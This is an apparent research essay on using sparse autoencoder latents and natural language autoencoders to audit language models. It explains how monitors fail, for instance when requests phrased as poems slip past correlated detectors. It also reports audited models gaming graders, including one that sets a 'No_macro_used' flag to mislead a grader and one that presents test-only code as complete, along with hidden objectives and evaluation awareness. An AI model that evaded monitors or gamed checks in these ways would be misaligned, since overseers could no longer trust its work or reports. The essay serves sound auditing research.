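Suppose a latent labeled "requests for dangerous instructions" fires on 95 percent of such requests. If the 5 percent it misses are scattered at random, someone who makes ten dangerous requests has about a one in ten trillion chance of avoiding detection every time. If it misses exactly the requests written as poems, someone who makes ten requests as poems avoids detection every time, even though the latent's average sensitivity is the same.

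This is also a problem when auditors combine monitors. If two monitors each miss 5 percent of requests independently, both will miss only 0.25 percent. If both miss the same requests, such as those written as poems, the second monitor adds nothing. Two latents from the same SAE could easily miss the same requests, especially if the SAE's training data contained few examples of that kind.

The evidence that safety-related latents have such exceptions is indirect. The "living room" latent that Kantamneni and colleagues found was nearly perfect in English but didn't activate on the French phrase. In the DeepMind study, 20 latents together separated harmful prompts from harmless ones in familiar datasets but did worse on new datasets with new jailbreaks. Because the latents were tested as a group, this result doesn't identify an exception in any one of them, but it shows that good results on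 familiar requests may not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

A probe may catch the requests that a latent misses, depending on why the latent misses them. If an SAE's "dangerous instructions" latent doesn't activate on dangerous poems because another latent has absorbed them, a probe should still work, as one did in detecting the S in "short". If the model itself doesn't represent the poems as dangerous, the probe will probably fail too, unless its training data includes such poems and the activations distinguish them in some other way.

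### Labels as hypotheses

A defender of labels can accept all of this and reply that a competent auditor uses a label only to decide what to investigate, then uses other methods to check whether the suspicion is right. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Position*, arguing that SAEs are less effective for acting on known concepts, such as detecting a given topic, but especially powerful for discovering concepts that a researcher couldn't have named in advance. By this argument, the DeepMind test and the search for "deception" latents both used SAEs for the wrong purpose.

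In one case from the benchmark of Sheshadri and colleagues, some versions of the model express skepticism about AI regulation when a conversation turns to specific legislation. Without extra tools, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs on one version, compared with 8 of 16 with SAE labels. The labels mentioned AI governance, regulation and criticism of government systems. They were too broad to describe the behavior, but they led the agent to ask about AI policy, and it learned from the conversation that the bias was limited to AI. The agent did even better with other tools, discovering the behavior in up to 15 of 16 runs.

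Marks likewise doesn't expect interpretability to require a complete and accurate account of a model. He thinks that if interpretability will ever be useful, a vague and approximate version should be useful already. He attributes only about a third of its value to discovering problems nobody anticipated, and most of it to overseeing a model's reasoning when no available data isolates the part of interest. For example, it may be hard to collect examples that distinguish a model that reports what it believes from one that reports what the user believes. Without such examples, a probe would have nothing to train on, while an SAE might already have separate latents for the two behaviors.

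Interventions can make a latent's inactivity more informative. If a "deception" latent is inactive, an auditor can set it to a typical activation and see whether the model starts to lie. They can also suppress it on texts where it does fire. If neither change affects the model's honesty, the latent's inactivity is weak evidence about whether the model is honest. To test a suspected safeguard, the auditor can turn on the inactive latent and check whether the model then declines, warns or objects.

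These checks address all three errors, but only once the auditor suspects a problem. A probe or a varied set of test prompts can expose the gaps in a latent, and an intervention can show whether a safeguard works. A label can raise that suspicion only if the auditor sees it and understands why it matters. A latent that stays inactive throughout a transcript gives the auditor no hypothesis to test, and a label that omits its exception suggests the wrong hypothesis.

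An agent can miss a behavior even when it gets a relevant label. In another case from the benchmark, a model writes code that handles only the test cases it has been given, and presents it as a complete solution. The SAE tool returned a label about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the behavior. Extra tools can also mislead an agent. Steering toward honesty often made models report faults they didn't have, and the agent followed up on these instead of looking elsewhere. Claude Haiku 4.5 is well behind current agents, which may use the same evidence better.

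### Explanations without latents

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid labels for individual latents altogether. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) converts a model's entire activation at one token into a few short paragraphs, and then tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. It consists of two altered copies of the model under study. A verbalizer $V$ reads the activation $h$ and writes a text $z$, and a reconstructor $R$ turns the text back into an activation. Training minimizes

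$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2\right], \qquad z \sim V(h).$$

The researchers trained the reconstructor with ordinary regression and the verbalizer with reinforcement learning, giving higher rewards to texts that led to better reconstructions. To keep the texts readable, they first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude, then penalized the verbalizer for drifting too far from that style. The finished NLAs recovered 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the activations.

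An NLA improved an auditing agent's results on the hidden-objective model, where an SAE had not. The agent could find the cause even without access to the model's training data. In a typical successful run, it asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate and applied the NLA to the answer. The NLA's text described the chocolate as an instance of a known reward-model bias, the concept the SAE lacked. When the agent could search only the first stage of the training data, which contained the invented documents, search alone worked well and the NLA added nothing.

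During the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, an NLA helped explain why the model used a macro after being told not to, then set a variable named "No_macro_used" to true. The NLA's texts described this as a way to mislead a grader, although the model's output never mentioned a grader.

The texts that NLAs produce also often contain false details about the input, such as the name of a Korean chronicle that the passage never mentions. The researchers therefore look for themes that recur over several tokens and confirm them by other means. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that there is a deeper problem. Because the training rewards only the reconstruction, a text can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. The paper adds that the advice to check every hypothesis independently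 is hardest to follow for hidden goals and deception, where auditors of a real model have no known answer to check against.

### Do natural language autoencoders report absences?

An NLA has no latent for "U.S. cities" that could fail to activate on "New York", so a label that omits such an exception can't mislead the NLA's user. The NLA could still omit something important.

An NLA's training gives it some reason to report absences. The instructions for Claude's summaries asked for the features that matter most for predicting the next words, and one example was a list that had promised three items but given only two. The reconstruction objective may also help. Suppose a "can't answer" signal is normally present when someone asks a question. The reconstructor would learn to include it by default, so the verbalizer would get a higher reward for conveying that the signal is missing. It might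 do so in positive terms, such as "the model recognizes the name". It would get no extra reward for reporting the absence of something the reconstructor wouldn't have included anyway. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues didn't test whether NLAs report absences, so this is only a prediction from how they are trained.

There is better evidence about what it means when an NLA's texts don't mention something. The researchers used NLAs to detect whether Claude Opus 4.6 represented a test as a test without saying so. On 16 evaluations, they took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and checked whether any of the NLA's texts for those tokens mentioned an evaluation. On ten of the evaluations, more than 5 percent of responses had such a mention, and on seven of those ten the model never said it suspected a test. In one further evaluation, which tempts the model to blackmail an engineer,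 the model's responses mentioned a possible test more often than the NLA's texts did. The NLA's texts did not mention a test even right next to these remarks.

The choice of layer also affects what an audit finds. On the hidden-objective model, an NLA trained just before the middle layer produced texts about reward-model biases. Another, trained two thirds of the way through the model, mentioned particular biases but not the reward model. An auditor who had only the later NLA might have concluded that the model didn't connect its habits with reward models.

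In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers relied on what an NLA's texts did not mention. They gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's texts referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the mismatch rather than planned to deceive. An attribution graph confirmed that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that more than on the calculator. The graph supports their account of where the answer came from, but their conclusion that there was no plan still depends partly on the lack of references to deception in the NLA's earlier texts.

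Anthropic's announcement for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes the method as "turning Claude's thoughts into text". Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who takes this literally will clear a model because no explanation incriminates it. That would be the same mistake as clearing the model because a "deception" latent did not activate.

Such omissions are more likely because describing activations takes a lot of compute. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. If 1 percent of a response's activations reveal the problem and the auditor reads descriptions for 50 random tokens, the chance of missing all the revealing activations is $0.99^{50}$, or about 61 percent.
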